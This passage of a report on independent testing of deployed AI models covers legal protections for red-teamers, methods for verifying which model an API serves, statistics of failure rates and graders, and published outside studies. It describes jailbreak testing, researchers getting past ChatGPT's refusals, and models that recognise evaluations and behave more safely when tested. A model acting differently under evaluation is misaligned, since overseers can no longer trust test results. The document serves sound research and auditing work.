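Longpre and colleagues respond to the objection that attackers would also claim a safe harbour. They argue that protection depends on people's conduct, which others can judge afterwards. Someone who steals users' data or immediately publishes a dangerous exploit has broken the rules and loses the protection. They borrow this argument from Abdo and colleagues, who had earlier proposed a safe harbour for social media research and argued that it would not enable any more malicious use.

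The argument works better for lawsuits than for account suspensions. A company can take months to decide whether to sue, but it may have to decide whether to suspend an account while an attack is in progress. An attacker who uses a false name has little reason to fear a later judgement, and a provider that waited for a judgement before acting would give the attacker more time.

Longpre and colleagues accept that a technical safe harbour needs a way to distinguish researchers from attackers, and they suggest two. Universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance, give them access through keys that the provider can trace, and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan plays a similar role for researchers seeking data from Meta's social media platforms. However, companies may accept only a few partners or exclude organisations that criticise them. Alternatively,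 providers could continue to suspend accounts as they do now but offer a transparent appeal, ideally reviewed by an independent body.

Advance approval would also spoil tests of whether a provider notices misuse spread across several accounts. Researchers who run these tests would benefit only from being able to appeal after their accounts are suspended.

### Computer-misuse law in the United States

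The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, applies to people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue. It is unclear whether someone who jailbreaks a model through a valid account has exceeded their access, so the proposed safe harbour would describe research as "authorised".

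Longpre and colleagues argue that the legal risk is real because companies have used the CFAA against security researchers. They also cite OpenAI's response to a lawsuit from the New York Times, in which OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. This is weaker evidence because OpenAI was defending itself against a large company, not suing an independent researcher.

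In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Its policy defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability, in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use the results primarily to promote security or safety.

The policy has two important gaps for people who test AI models. It concerns criminal charges, so a company can still sue. It also refers to security flaws, which may not include a model giving biased medical advice. Longpre and colleagues had to extend the department's definition to cover what they call safety research. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that Congress, similarly, encourages companies to protect security research but has not done the same for research on AI safety.

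### Copyright law and the 2024 decision

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. These works include computer programs, so the law can affect people who look for flaws in software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who directs the US Copyright Office.

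In the cycle that ended in October 2024, petitioners asked for an exemption for research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* says the exemption would have covered research on biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing outputs. Academic researchers supported the petition, as did the Hacking Policy Council and HackerOne, which runs bug bounties and disclosure programmes for other organisations.

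The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian accepted her advice. Her main reason was that the researchers' problems came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201. Levy's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* quotes her conclusion that an exemption "would not ameliorate their concerns". Her reasoning is convincing as far as account suspensions go. An exemption would have protected researchers from claims that they had bypassed a technical measure, but a provider could still have closed their accounts for breaking its terms.

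Perlmutter also found too little evidence that section 1201 had deterred researchers, according to HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*. She acknowledged that the trustworthiness of AI systems was important, but suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to deal with it. Suzy Wilson, a Copyright Office official quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), said the decision was not a statement on whether the research itself was good policy. Another government agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, had made a different recommendation.

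Some supporters of the petition were pleased with the reasoning. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reports the Office's clarification that common AI research techniques do not violate section 1201 on their own. Researchers who use these techniques can now cite an official document if a company threatens a claim. However, Security Magazine warned that other techniques might still carry a risk. Anyone planning a less common test should therefore check whether the Register discusses it in the full recommendation, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024).

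The existing exemption for security research seems likely to continue in the next round, which will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The computer scientists Blaze and Bellovin have petitioned to renew it. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which needs a full review because opponents objected.

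The Office has grouped the proposals for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Its summary of the proceeding doesn't list their subjects, but researchers can check the notice of 28 October 2026 to see whether any of them covers AI testing. Supporters of an exemption have until 7 December to submit evidence, and opponents have until 22 February 2027. Given the 2024 decision, the most useful evidence would be specific cases in which section 1201 itself, rather than a provider's terms, stopped someone from doing research.

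### Consumer law in the European Union

EU law gives some users a different argument. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a term can be unfair if it is contrary to good faith and creates a significant imbalance that harms the consumer. Pandit and colleagues argue that the terms of AI services may be unfair by this test. For example, the terms make users responsible for every output, even though the provider controls the model and gives users no guidance on how to avoid a violation.

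They also object to how providers word their bans on reverse engineering, which may apply only as far as the law allows. Users then have to work out which law applies and whether it overrides the ban. Some may give up research they have a legal right to do.

Most of the providers accept that a European consumer's local law applies. DeepSeek's terms stated that only Chinese law did, wherever the user lived.

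It is uncertain how much this would help a researcher. A court might not accept Pandit and colleagues' legal argument, and consumer law may not protect someone who tests models as part of their job. Even if a court refused to enforce a ban on jailbreaking, the provider might have other grounds for closing the account. The EU's Code of Practice offers more direct protection from retaliation, but apparently only to evaluators a developer has admitted.

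### HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research

In January 2026 HackerOne published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that its customers can adopt. It builds on the company's 2022 safe harbour for traditional software. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* says the AI version covers tests of model behaviour, unintended outputs, safety bypasses and robustness. This includes much of the work that developers' older, security-only promises left out.

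According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, an organisation that adopts HackerOne's framework promises to recognise good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it and grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service. It also promises to support researchers if someone else pursues a claim over the authorised work.

HackerOne says an organisation should not decide alone whether research was in good faith. If the organisation and the researcher can't agree, they should look to best practices and standards. The organisation also can't withdraw the protection retroactively. These rules address the sole discretion that Meta and Anthropic reserved in 2024, although HackerOne doesn't name an independent body to settle disputes.

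HackerOne turns on the older safe harbour by default for every new programme, but organisations have to opt in to the AI safe harbour. To withdraw from it, they have to ask HackerOne to switch it off. Adopting it doesn't change which products a programme covers, so if a developer's programme includes its website but not its model, the model stays excluded.

The framework is closer to a legal safe harbour than a technical one, because neither HackerOne's guide nor the report on the launch mentions a promise to keep researchers' accounts open or to hear appeals. The exemption from terms of service might prevent some suspensions, but its scope will depend on each programme's wording.

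It also covers only AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. If a bank adopts the framework for a customer-service assistant that runs on another company's model, it can authorise tests of the assistant but can't give permission on the model developer's behalf. The bank's promise may not help if the developer's systems detect the tests and cut off access.

Neither HackerOne's guide nor the report on the framework's launch names a frontier developer that has adopted it. A researcher can check a particular programme on HackerOne by looking for the AI safe harbour badge and reading the linked guidelines. Without the badge, the researcher has only what the developer promises in its own policies.

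### What a company cannot promise

A company can agree not to sue, but it can't give anyone immunity from prosecution. Many violations of the CFAA are crimes. Violating section 1201 can also be a crime if the person acts wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. The financial condition could apply to researchers who sell their findings or work for a security company.

Longpre and colleagues warn that knowingly prompting a model to produce certain content can be a crime in some jurisdictions, particularly with image and video generators. A researcher who tests whether a model will create sexual images of children could therefore commit an offence, and the developer's consent would not necessarily change that. They recommend that governments provide clear guidelines for this kind of testing and, where appropriate, a safe harbour. They think guaranteeing protection may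 require a new law, though a policy statement like the Justice Department's could also help.

A company also can't waive other people's rights. A test might expose a stranger's personal data, reproduce an artist's work or interfere with a service that the model connects to, and the people affected could still make a claim. Under the promises that HackerOne and Longpre et al. propose, the company would support the researcher but could not stop the case.

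If a report to the software company GitHub's bug bounty programme affects a third party, GitHub may pass on details that don't identify the researcher, but only after that party has promised not to take legal action. It shares the researcher's name only with their written permission. An AI developer could do the same when a flaw also affects companies that build on its model.

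## Designing a test that supports a conclusion

A researcher who tests a hosted model sends a request that names the model and gets text back. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a study of companies that host open-weight models, points out that the name is only the provider's claim. Anyone who reports that a model is unsafe therefore needs evidence of which model answered, as well as enough answers and a reliable way to score them.

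### Which model answered

Providers can change a model's behaviour after release without changing its name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from 2025. On the social network X, rogue employees or faulty updates altered the system prompt of xAI's Grok three times. At Anthropic, infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected the bugs. At their peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A researcher testing that model at the time could have collected a mixture of normal and degraded answers under one name.

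A provider might also send some requests to a cheaper model when traffic is heavy, or choose a model based on the question. Companies that host open-weight models can save money by quantising them, which means storing the weights at lower numerical precision. The quantised model keeps the original name but may answer differently.

A hosting company can serve a different model under the same version name. In January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with about twice as many parameters. It announced this in a public changelog, but a researcher who repeated an old test without reading it would have tested the wrong model.

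Resellers are the riskiest source of model access. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't offer it. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. The team tested 24 endpoints at three of the services by comparing their answers with those of known models. Eleven matched a different model from the one advertised. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Such a match is strong evidence but not proof. On six endpoints the team set up itself, the method gave the right verdict 96% of the time.

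Testing a model through a reseller can make it look safer or more dangerous than it is. Under one jailbreak method, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness through Google's own interface, but only about 0.67 through three resellers. Under another method, one reseller's GPT-5-mini scored 0.04, twice the official figure. Researchers making claims about a developer's model should therefore test it through the developer's own service where they can.

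They should also keep a record that would let someone else judge what they tested:

- the date and time of each request
- the company and the endpoint that received it
- the exact version name in the request, and any version name in the response
- the settings, including the system prompt, length limit and temperature (which controls how randomly the model chooses its words)
- full transcripts, including refusals, errors and repeated attempts

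### Comparing an endpoint with a reference

Even identical copies of a model usually give different answers to the same prompt, because models choose words partly at random. A two-sample test checks whether two sets of answers differ by more than this randomness would explain. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, were the first to treat the checking of language model endpoints as a problem of this kind. Their test has four steps:

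1. Collect several answers to each of a set of prompts, both from the endpoint and from a reference, such as the published weights running on the researcher's own hardware. Use the same settings for both.
2. Compare answers to the same prompt in pairs, and count the positions at which they have the same character or token (the word fragments a model reads and writes).
3. Calculate the distance *D* = *S*(reference, reference) + *S*(endpoint, endpoint) − 2*S*(reference, endpoint), where *S* is the average similarity between answers from the two sources. If the two sources behave identically, *D* should be close to zero.
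4. Shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate *D*. If the original value is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the endpoint differs from the reference at the 5% significance level.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 short passages from Wikipedia as prompts and collected an average of ten answers to each. The test's median power (its chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4% across several kinds of quantisation and watermarking. The test was much worse at distinguishing full-precision weights from 16-bit ones.

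"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. It compared each endpoint with the same model run at full precision and at 16-bit precision, and counted the endpoint as failing only if it differed from both. Eleven endpoints failed, including all of Perplexity's. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Percy Liang, a coauthor, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider learned of the results before publication.

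A failed test shows that an endpoint differs from the reference, but it doesn't show why, or whether the answers are worse. In a coding test, larger distances from the reference correlated only moderately with larger differences in accuracy. A pass applies only to the prompts tested. For the two smaller Llama models, prompts about coding and general instructions exposed more failures than the Wikipedia passages did. A safety researcher should therefore include prompts like those in the main study in the test.

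An outsider can't run the weights of a closed model, so they need another reference to compare against. To check a reseller, they can use the developer's official interface. To check the developer, they can compare its endpoint's current answers with ones they collected earlier, which shows whether the model has changed but not whether it was originally the advertised one. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) recommends such a test before claiming that two providers serve the same model, and recommends reporting results separately for the exact version, the variant and the wider model family.

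### Cheaper and more robust tests since 2025

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that repeating Gao and colleagues' test every hour on one endpoint would cost about $146 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $0.14 for the paper's own method. That method sends the single letter "x" and records the log-probabilities of the first token in the reply, which shift when almost anything about the model changes.

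The team checked 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. None occurred on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The team had no independent record of actual changes. When it asked four providers about earlier cases, two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

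Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned log-probabilities. The 2026 study by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues does without them by finding prompts for which two words are almost equally likely to begin the response. Even a small change to the model can then change which word comes first, and this is visible in ordinary text. Over 23 days, the method found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints, including Together AI's switch from the old Mistral model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses one fixed set of prompts for every endpoint, so it doesn't have to search for special ones.

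A dishonest provider is harder to catch. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how such a provider could recognise benchmark questions and answer them with the advertised model, or mix that model's answers with those from a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) offers a test designed to resist these tactics. *API-TAIL* (2026), a study from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, evaluated this test and Gao and colleagues' test with 200 requests, after adjusting both to tolerate the different settings that honest providers use. Neither could detect a provider that replaced 10% of its answers.

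API-TAIL's method runs the advertised model locally and measures how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. It corrects for any shift that affects all the answers, which an honest provider's settings could cause, and then counts the answers that still look unusual. With 200 requests, it detected the main substitutes between 33% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and settings. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. In one set-up, it never detected an older version of the same model, even with 400 requests.

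Hidden system prompts can also make an honest provider look dishonest. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added system prompts to unchanged models. Gao and colleagues' test then wrongly reported a different model 67% of the time, and the rank-based test did so 53% of the time. Wang and colleagues' own method gives a model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and records which it chooses. This method was wrong in 7% of cases, and it told apart all 630 pairs of different models.

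The best test depends on what the researcher wants to know. Someone checking whether a reseller has swapped the model should use a method whose results don't depend on the system prompt, but a researcher measuring how often a product gives dangerous advice needs to know if the system prompt has changed, because that could change the advice.

If a provider lets users fix the random seed, which determines the randomness in the model's output, a researcher with the weights can try to reproduce each answer token by token. *DiFR* (2025) reports that this method reveals serious misconfigurations of Llama 3.1 8B within a few thousand tokens.

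### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known study of a model changing over time also shows how the choice of questions can mislead. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One test asked the models to reason step by step about whether a number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Many people took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

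Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), computer scientists at Princeton, disagreed. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, they pointed out that every number in the paper's original test was prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but saw no evidence that it had lost a capability. Developers regularly adjust behaviour through fine-tuning, but a model's capabilities come mainly from its much longer initial training.

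The figures above come from a revised version of the paper, which used 500 primes and 500 composites. In that version, GPT-4 got most numbers of both kinds right in March. The choice of composites may explain the disagreement. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, many of which are easy to recognize as composite because they are even or end in 5. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes, both above 30, so none of their composites could be recognized that way.

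Even the revised result doesn't show that GPT-4 lost a capability. Its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4 because the June version ignored the instruction to reason step by step. It called almost every number composite, which is enough to score about 50% on a test that is half primes. A different prompt might have restored the step-by-step reasoning. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to tell whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

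A refusal in a safety test doesn't show that a model lacks a capability. To support a claim about capability, a researcher should try several wordings, include questions with different correct answers, and read some transcripts before trusting the score.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a researcher tries a model 300 times and it never fails. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is 0.99%, so the researcher can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. If people use the product a million times a day, there could still be up to about 10,000 failures a day.

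If no failures occur in *n* trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is approximately 3/*n*. Showing that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 uses would therefore take about 30,000 failure-free trials, which a provider's rate limits may not allow.

These figures assume that the trials are independent and represent the uses in question. Sending 30 prompts ten times each produces 300 answers, but may reveal little more than sending each prompt once. If the model always responds to a given prompt the same way, the researcher has only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound rises to 9.5%.

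Comparing two dates takes more trials than many people expect. Suppose a model's failure rate rises from 10% to 15%, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. The number of trials needed at each date is

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates and *p̄* is their average, 12.5%. This gives about 686 trials at each date, or 1,372 in total. With only 300 at each date, the chance of detecting the change would be about 46%, so finding no significant difference would be weak evidence that the model had stayed the same.

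The researcher also has to choose the number of trials before the first test date, since the provider may have retired the old version by the second. Testing many types of failure at once makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% even if nothing has changed. Naming the main comparison in advance and applying a stricter threshold to the rest reduces this risk.

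### Ordinary and adversarial prompts

To estimate how often a model fails in everyday use, a researcher needs prompts that resemble everyday use. Public collections of real conversations, such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, are one source, although their users may differ from a particular product's customers. The failure rate applies to the population the prompts came from, so a rate from general conversations may be much too low for teenagers asking about self-harm.

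People write adversarial prompts to make a model fail. JailbreakBench, one of the sets that Zhang and colleagues used, contains 100 harmful requests spread evenly over ten categories of misuse. If an attack succeeds on 40 of them, its success rate on that set is 40%. Multiplying that rate by the number of daily users wouldn't estimate harm, because the set doesn't reflect how often people make such requests or use that attack.

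A single success shows that a safeguard can fail, so a search for weaknesses doesn't need a random sample. But a search that finds nothing shows only that these testers did not succeed with the methods and time they had. Results also depend on the number of attempts, because an attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Researchers should therefore report how many attempts they allowed for each request, and whether they counted a request as a success if any attempt worked.

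### Using a model as a grader

People can't read tens of thousands of answers, so researchers often ask another model to score them. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini written criteria for judging whether an answer was valid and harmful. These models make mistakes, and when failures are rare, even a small share of false alarms can distort the result.

Suppose a grader flags 90% of real failures and 5% of good answers. If the model's true failure rate is 2%, then 1,000 answers contain 20 failures and 980 good answers. The grader flags 18 of the failures and 49 of the good answers, so nearly three-quarters of its flags are wrong, and the observed failure rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate.

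A researcher who knows the grader's error rates can correct for this:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, the true rate of 2%.

The researcher has to estimate the error rates by having people check a sample of answers, and the correction is only as accurate as those estimates. If the checkers find that the grader wrongly flagged 10 of 200 good answers, the false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 9%. An observed rate of 6.7% could then reflect a true rate anywhere from zero to about 5%. When failures are this rare, it is often better to have people check every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest to estimate how many failures the grader missed.

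The grader's error rates may differ between models, for instance if one model writes longer or vaguer refusals, so a researcher comparing two models should check the grader on answers from both. The grader can also change over time, so the researcher should record its version and instructions. If the researcher saves full transcripts, the same grader can score the old and new answers together.

### Models that recognise a test

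A low failure rate may be misleading if the model behaved well because it recognised the test, which was Apollo Research's concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute questioned two later models after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned unprompted that it was being evaluated only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Someone who only searched the transcripts for such remarks would have wrongly concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

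There is also evidence that recognising a test affects how models behave. The same paper cites an experiment in which Schoen and colleagues (2025) added reasoning about being tested to models' chains of thought or removed it, which changed how often the models took covert actions. Other work it cites found that models that mention being tested often behave more safely, but this is weaker evidence because something else about those tests could explain both the mention and the safer behaviour.

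Researchers with white-box access can look inside a model for signs that it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of six models. Given one test prompt and one prompt from ordinary use, the classifier could tell which was which more than 70% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the models contain information that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but not that this information affects their behavior.

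A third party testing a hosted model can't inspect those values, but it can vary how artificial the test looks. For example, it can send each request in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test, such as an invented company or an implausibly easy chance to cheat, and one that reads like real work. If the model fails more often in the realistic version, a likely explanation is that it recognised the artificial one as a test, and the realistic version gives the better estimate of how it behaves in use. Equal failure rates are harder to interpret, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests or neither.

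## What outside tests of deployed systems have found

Outsiders have tested deployed systems by asking ordinary questions, posing as vulnerable users, counting images that a system posted publicly, and running downloaded models on their own hardware. Reported failure rates range from about 6% to more than 90%. They can't be ranked, because each depends on who wrote the prompts and what the graders counted as a failure.

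### Journalists grading news answers

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest tests using ordinary questions. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions came from audiences' searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They assessed accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own.

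At least one significant issue appeared in 45% of the answers, and 81% had a problem of some kind. Sourcing was the most common significant issue, affecting 31% of answers, compared with 20% for accuracy. Excluding sourcing, 9% of answers to a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had significant issues, compared with 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?"

Gemini did by far the worst overall, mostly because of its sourcing. It had significant issues in 76% of its answers, against 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. The sourcing category includes answers that gave no direct source. But Gemini did best on the general question about factual accuracy, according to the tallies in the report's appendix, with significant issues in 14% of its answers, compared with 16% for Perplexity, 18% for Copilot and 20% for ChatGPT. Sourcing still matters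 because readers can't check an answer without a source, although only 4% of people surveyed in 27 markets say they often or always click through from a chatbot to the original, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*.

The BBC had run a similar test a few months earlier. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in that test to 37% in the later one.

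The test differed from ordinary use in two ways. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test. City AM's *ChatGPT sidelines BBC as AI news skews sources* reports that in a later study by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, ChatGPT and Gemini did not cite the BBC in any of their answers to news questions. People who use those assistants may therefore get answers built from sources quite different from those used in the test.

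The journalists who graded the answers also had a stake in the result, because their employers want more control over how AI companies use their journalism, and the EBU is pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information and media. Blind grading reduces the risk that they favoured one assistant over another, but not the risk that they were strict with all of them. The study also has no comparison with human summaries of the same news, which would help readers judge how bad 45% is.

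Reuters asked the companies for comment, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*. The companies could answer that their products have changed since the test. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o, the default model in the free version of ChatGPT during the test, with GPT-5 by the time the report appeared.

### Later tests with ordinary questions

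Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, a Polish readership research company, repeated the EBU study with 60 queries to each of three assistants and published the results in January 2026. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości* (Markowska, 2026) reports significant errors in 46% of answers, almost exactly the EBU's figure. The match is partly a coincidence, because the Polish test also covered health, gardening and women's magazines, where error rates reached 60% or more. The rate was 33% on material from national daily newspapers, which is closest to the EBU's questions.

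From mid-July 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same 22 factual questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day for ten weeks. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish report on the study, says that the chatbots usually answered correctly and resisted well-established misinformation. However, some answers changed from day to day. Several models gave the right year for England's last major football trophy on some days and the wrong one on others. DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister in mid-September, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

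Repeating the questions daily also let the charity work out how some errors arose. On 4 August, Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of migrants who had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year. It had taken the total up to 1 August and subtracted July's arrivals, but not those on 1 August. A single round of questions would probably have missed this error or recorded it as an unexplained wrong number. However, 22 questions are too few to show how often chatbots are wrong in general.

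In an earlier analysis, published in August, Full Fact (2026) asked models harder questions, about fake content and false claims already circulating online. Several models repeated misinformation both before and after the charity published its fact checks.

Before the US midterm elections, Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates models, found at least one factual error in nearly 40% of election answers from eight chatbots. UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors*, which relays a report in The Japan Times, says the models did worse on voting procedures than on candidates. For instance, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave election day as the deadline for requesting a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, a week too late. Google replied that it applies strict quality controls to election topics, and Anthropic did not respond. Forum AI sells evaluations, so alarming results are good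 for its business. A several-paragraph answer also has more chances to contain an error than a one-line reply, which is one reason Forum AI's figure and Full Fact's finding that chatbots are usually right can both be true.

The same report describes a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The test shows how quickly such results go out of date. Google's AI Overviews, Gemini and Copilot all repeated a false accusation against a Texas politician from a video that had probably been altered with AI. After fact-checkers debunked the video, the same tools cited them. Microsoft said that reliable information had been lacking at first. The tools had better pages to search the second time, and nothing suggests that the models had improved.

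Other testers ask for the unwanted material directly. Reporters Without Borders (RSF), which campaigns for press freedom, asked chatbots in French, from Paris, for news from Russian state outlets under EU sanctions. Playtech's *ChatGPT, Grok și Claude au distribuit știri din presa rusă sancționată* reports that ChatGPT, Grok and Claude supplied summaries, quotations and links. Gemini refused several requests, and Meta AI refused them all. OpenAI said it was examining the findings, and Anthropic said it was reviewing its search function. RSF's test shows that Meta AI had a safeguard that was missing or unreliable in the other chatbots. It does not show how often people come across sanctioned outlets when they simply ask for the news.

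### Researchers posing as teenagers

For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online harm, tested ChatGPT with direct requests. They opened accounts as three invented 13-year-olds: Bridget, who asked about self-harm and suicide; Sophie, who asked about eating disorders; and Brad, who asked about alcohol and drugs. ChatGPT accepted any date of birth a user entered. Each researcher worked through 20 prepared prompts in conversations of up to two hours.

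CCDH then sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through OpenAI's API and judged 53% of the 1,200 answers harmful. Nearly half of the harmful answers also offered a follow-up, in some cases encouraging the user to go further. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and found that ChatGPT often gave standard warnings, but also detailed and personal guidance on drug use, extreme diets and self-harm, according to the Business Standard's *New report reveals ChatGPT's alarming responses to teens on sensitive issues*. OpenAI replied that it was still working on how the chatbot recognises and responds to sensitive situations.

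The prompts can be criticised as leading, because CCDH wrote them in advance to ask about dangerous subjects. According to *Fake friend*, Commbox's summary of the report, the researchers also got round ChatGPT's refusals with a simple excuse. Most teenagers don't use ChatGPT this way, so the results don't show that half of its answers to teenagers are harmful.

CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, said the aim was to test the chatbot's guardrails. That is a fair reply, because safeguards exist for unusual conversations, and a teenager in distress may well ask a direct question and try again after a refusal. A fixed list of questions can also be reused on later models. But Ahmed's claim that there were "practically no guardrails" goes beyond the evidence, since 47% of the answers were not harmful. According to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*,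 Common Sense Media, which rates technology for families, had judged ChatGPT a "moderate risk" for teenagers and safer than chatbots built to play romantic partners.

The 53% figure comes from the programming interface rather than the app that teenagers use. The long conversations in the app are better evidence about the product, but there were only three sets of them. The 1,200 answers came from only 60 prompts, so they amount to far fewer than 1,200 independent trials.

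In October 2025, CCDH published a follow-up comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4o on 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, among other subjects. CCDH judged 63 of GPT-5's answers and 52 of GPT-4o's harmful, and concluded that the newer model was worse. If the answers were independent, a gap at least that large would appear about 15% of the time between two equally safe models, so the evidence for a decline is weak. The results do show that the upgrade had not solved the problem. OpenAI objected that CCDH had again used the programming interface, without the extra safeguards in ChatGPT, and that the tests came before improvements it made in early October. Repeating the test in the app could answer both points, but it would take far longer because someone has to hold the conversations by hand.

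### Counting Grok's public images

At the end of December 2025, users of X began asking xAI's Grok to alter photographs of women, and sometimes children, to make them look nearly undressed. Grok posted the results as public replies, so researchers could collect them without having to write any prompts.

AI Forensics, a European non-profit, analysed about 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing, most of them women, and that 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

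CCDH went a step further and estimated a total. Its report, published on 22 January 2026, covers the 11 days from 29 December, when X introduced a simple way to edit pictures with Grok, to 8 January. Grok posted about 4.6 million images in that period, and CCDH examined a random sample of 20,000. The calculation is simple:

estimated total = share of the sample × number of images posted

About 65% of the sampled images were sexualised by CCDH's definition, which extrapolates to a total of roughly 3 million. About 0.5% of the sample, or some 100 images, appeared to show children in a sexualised way, which extrapolates to roughly 23,000.

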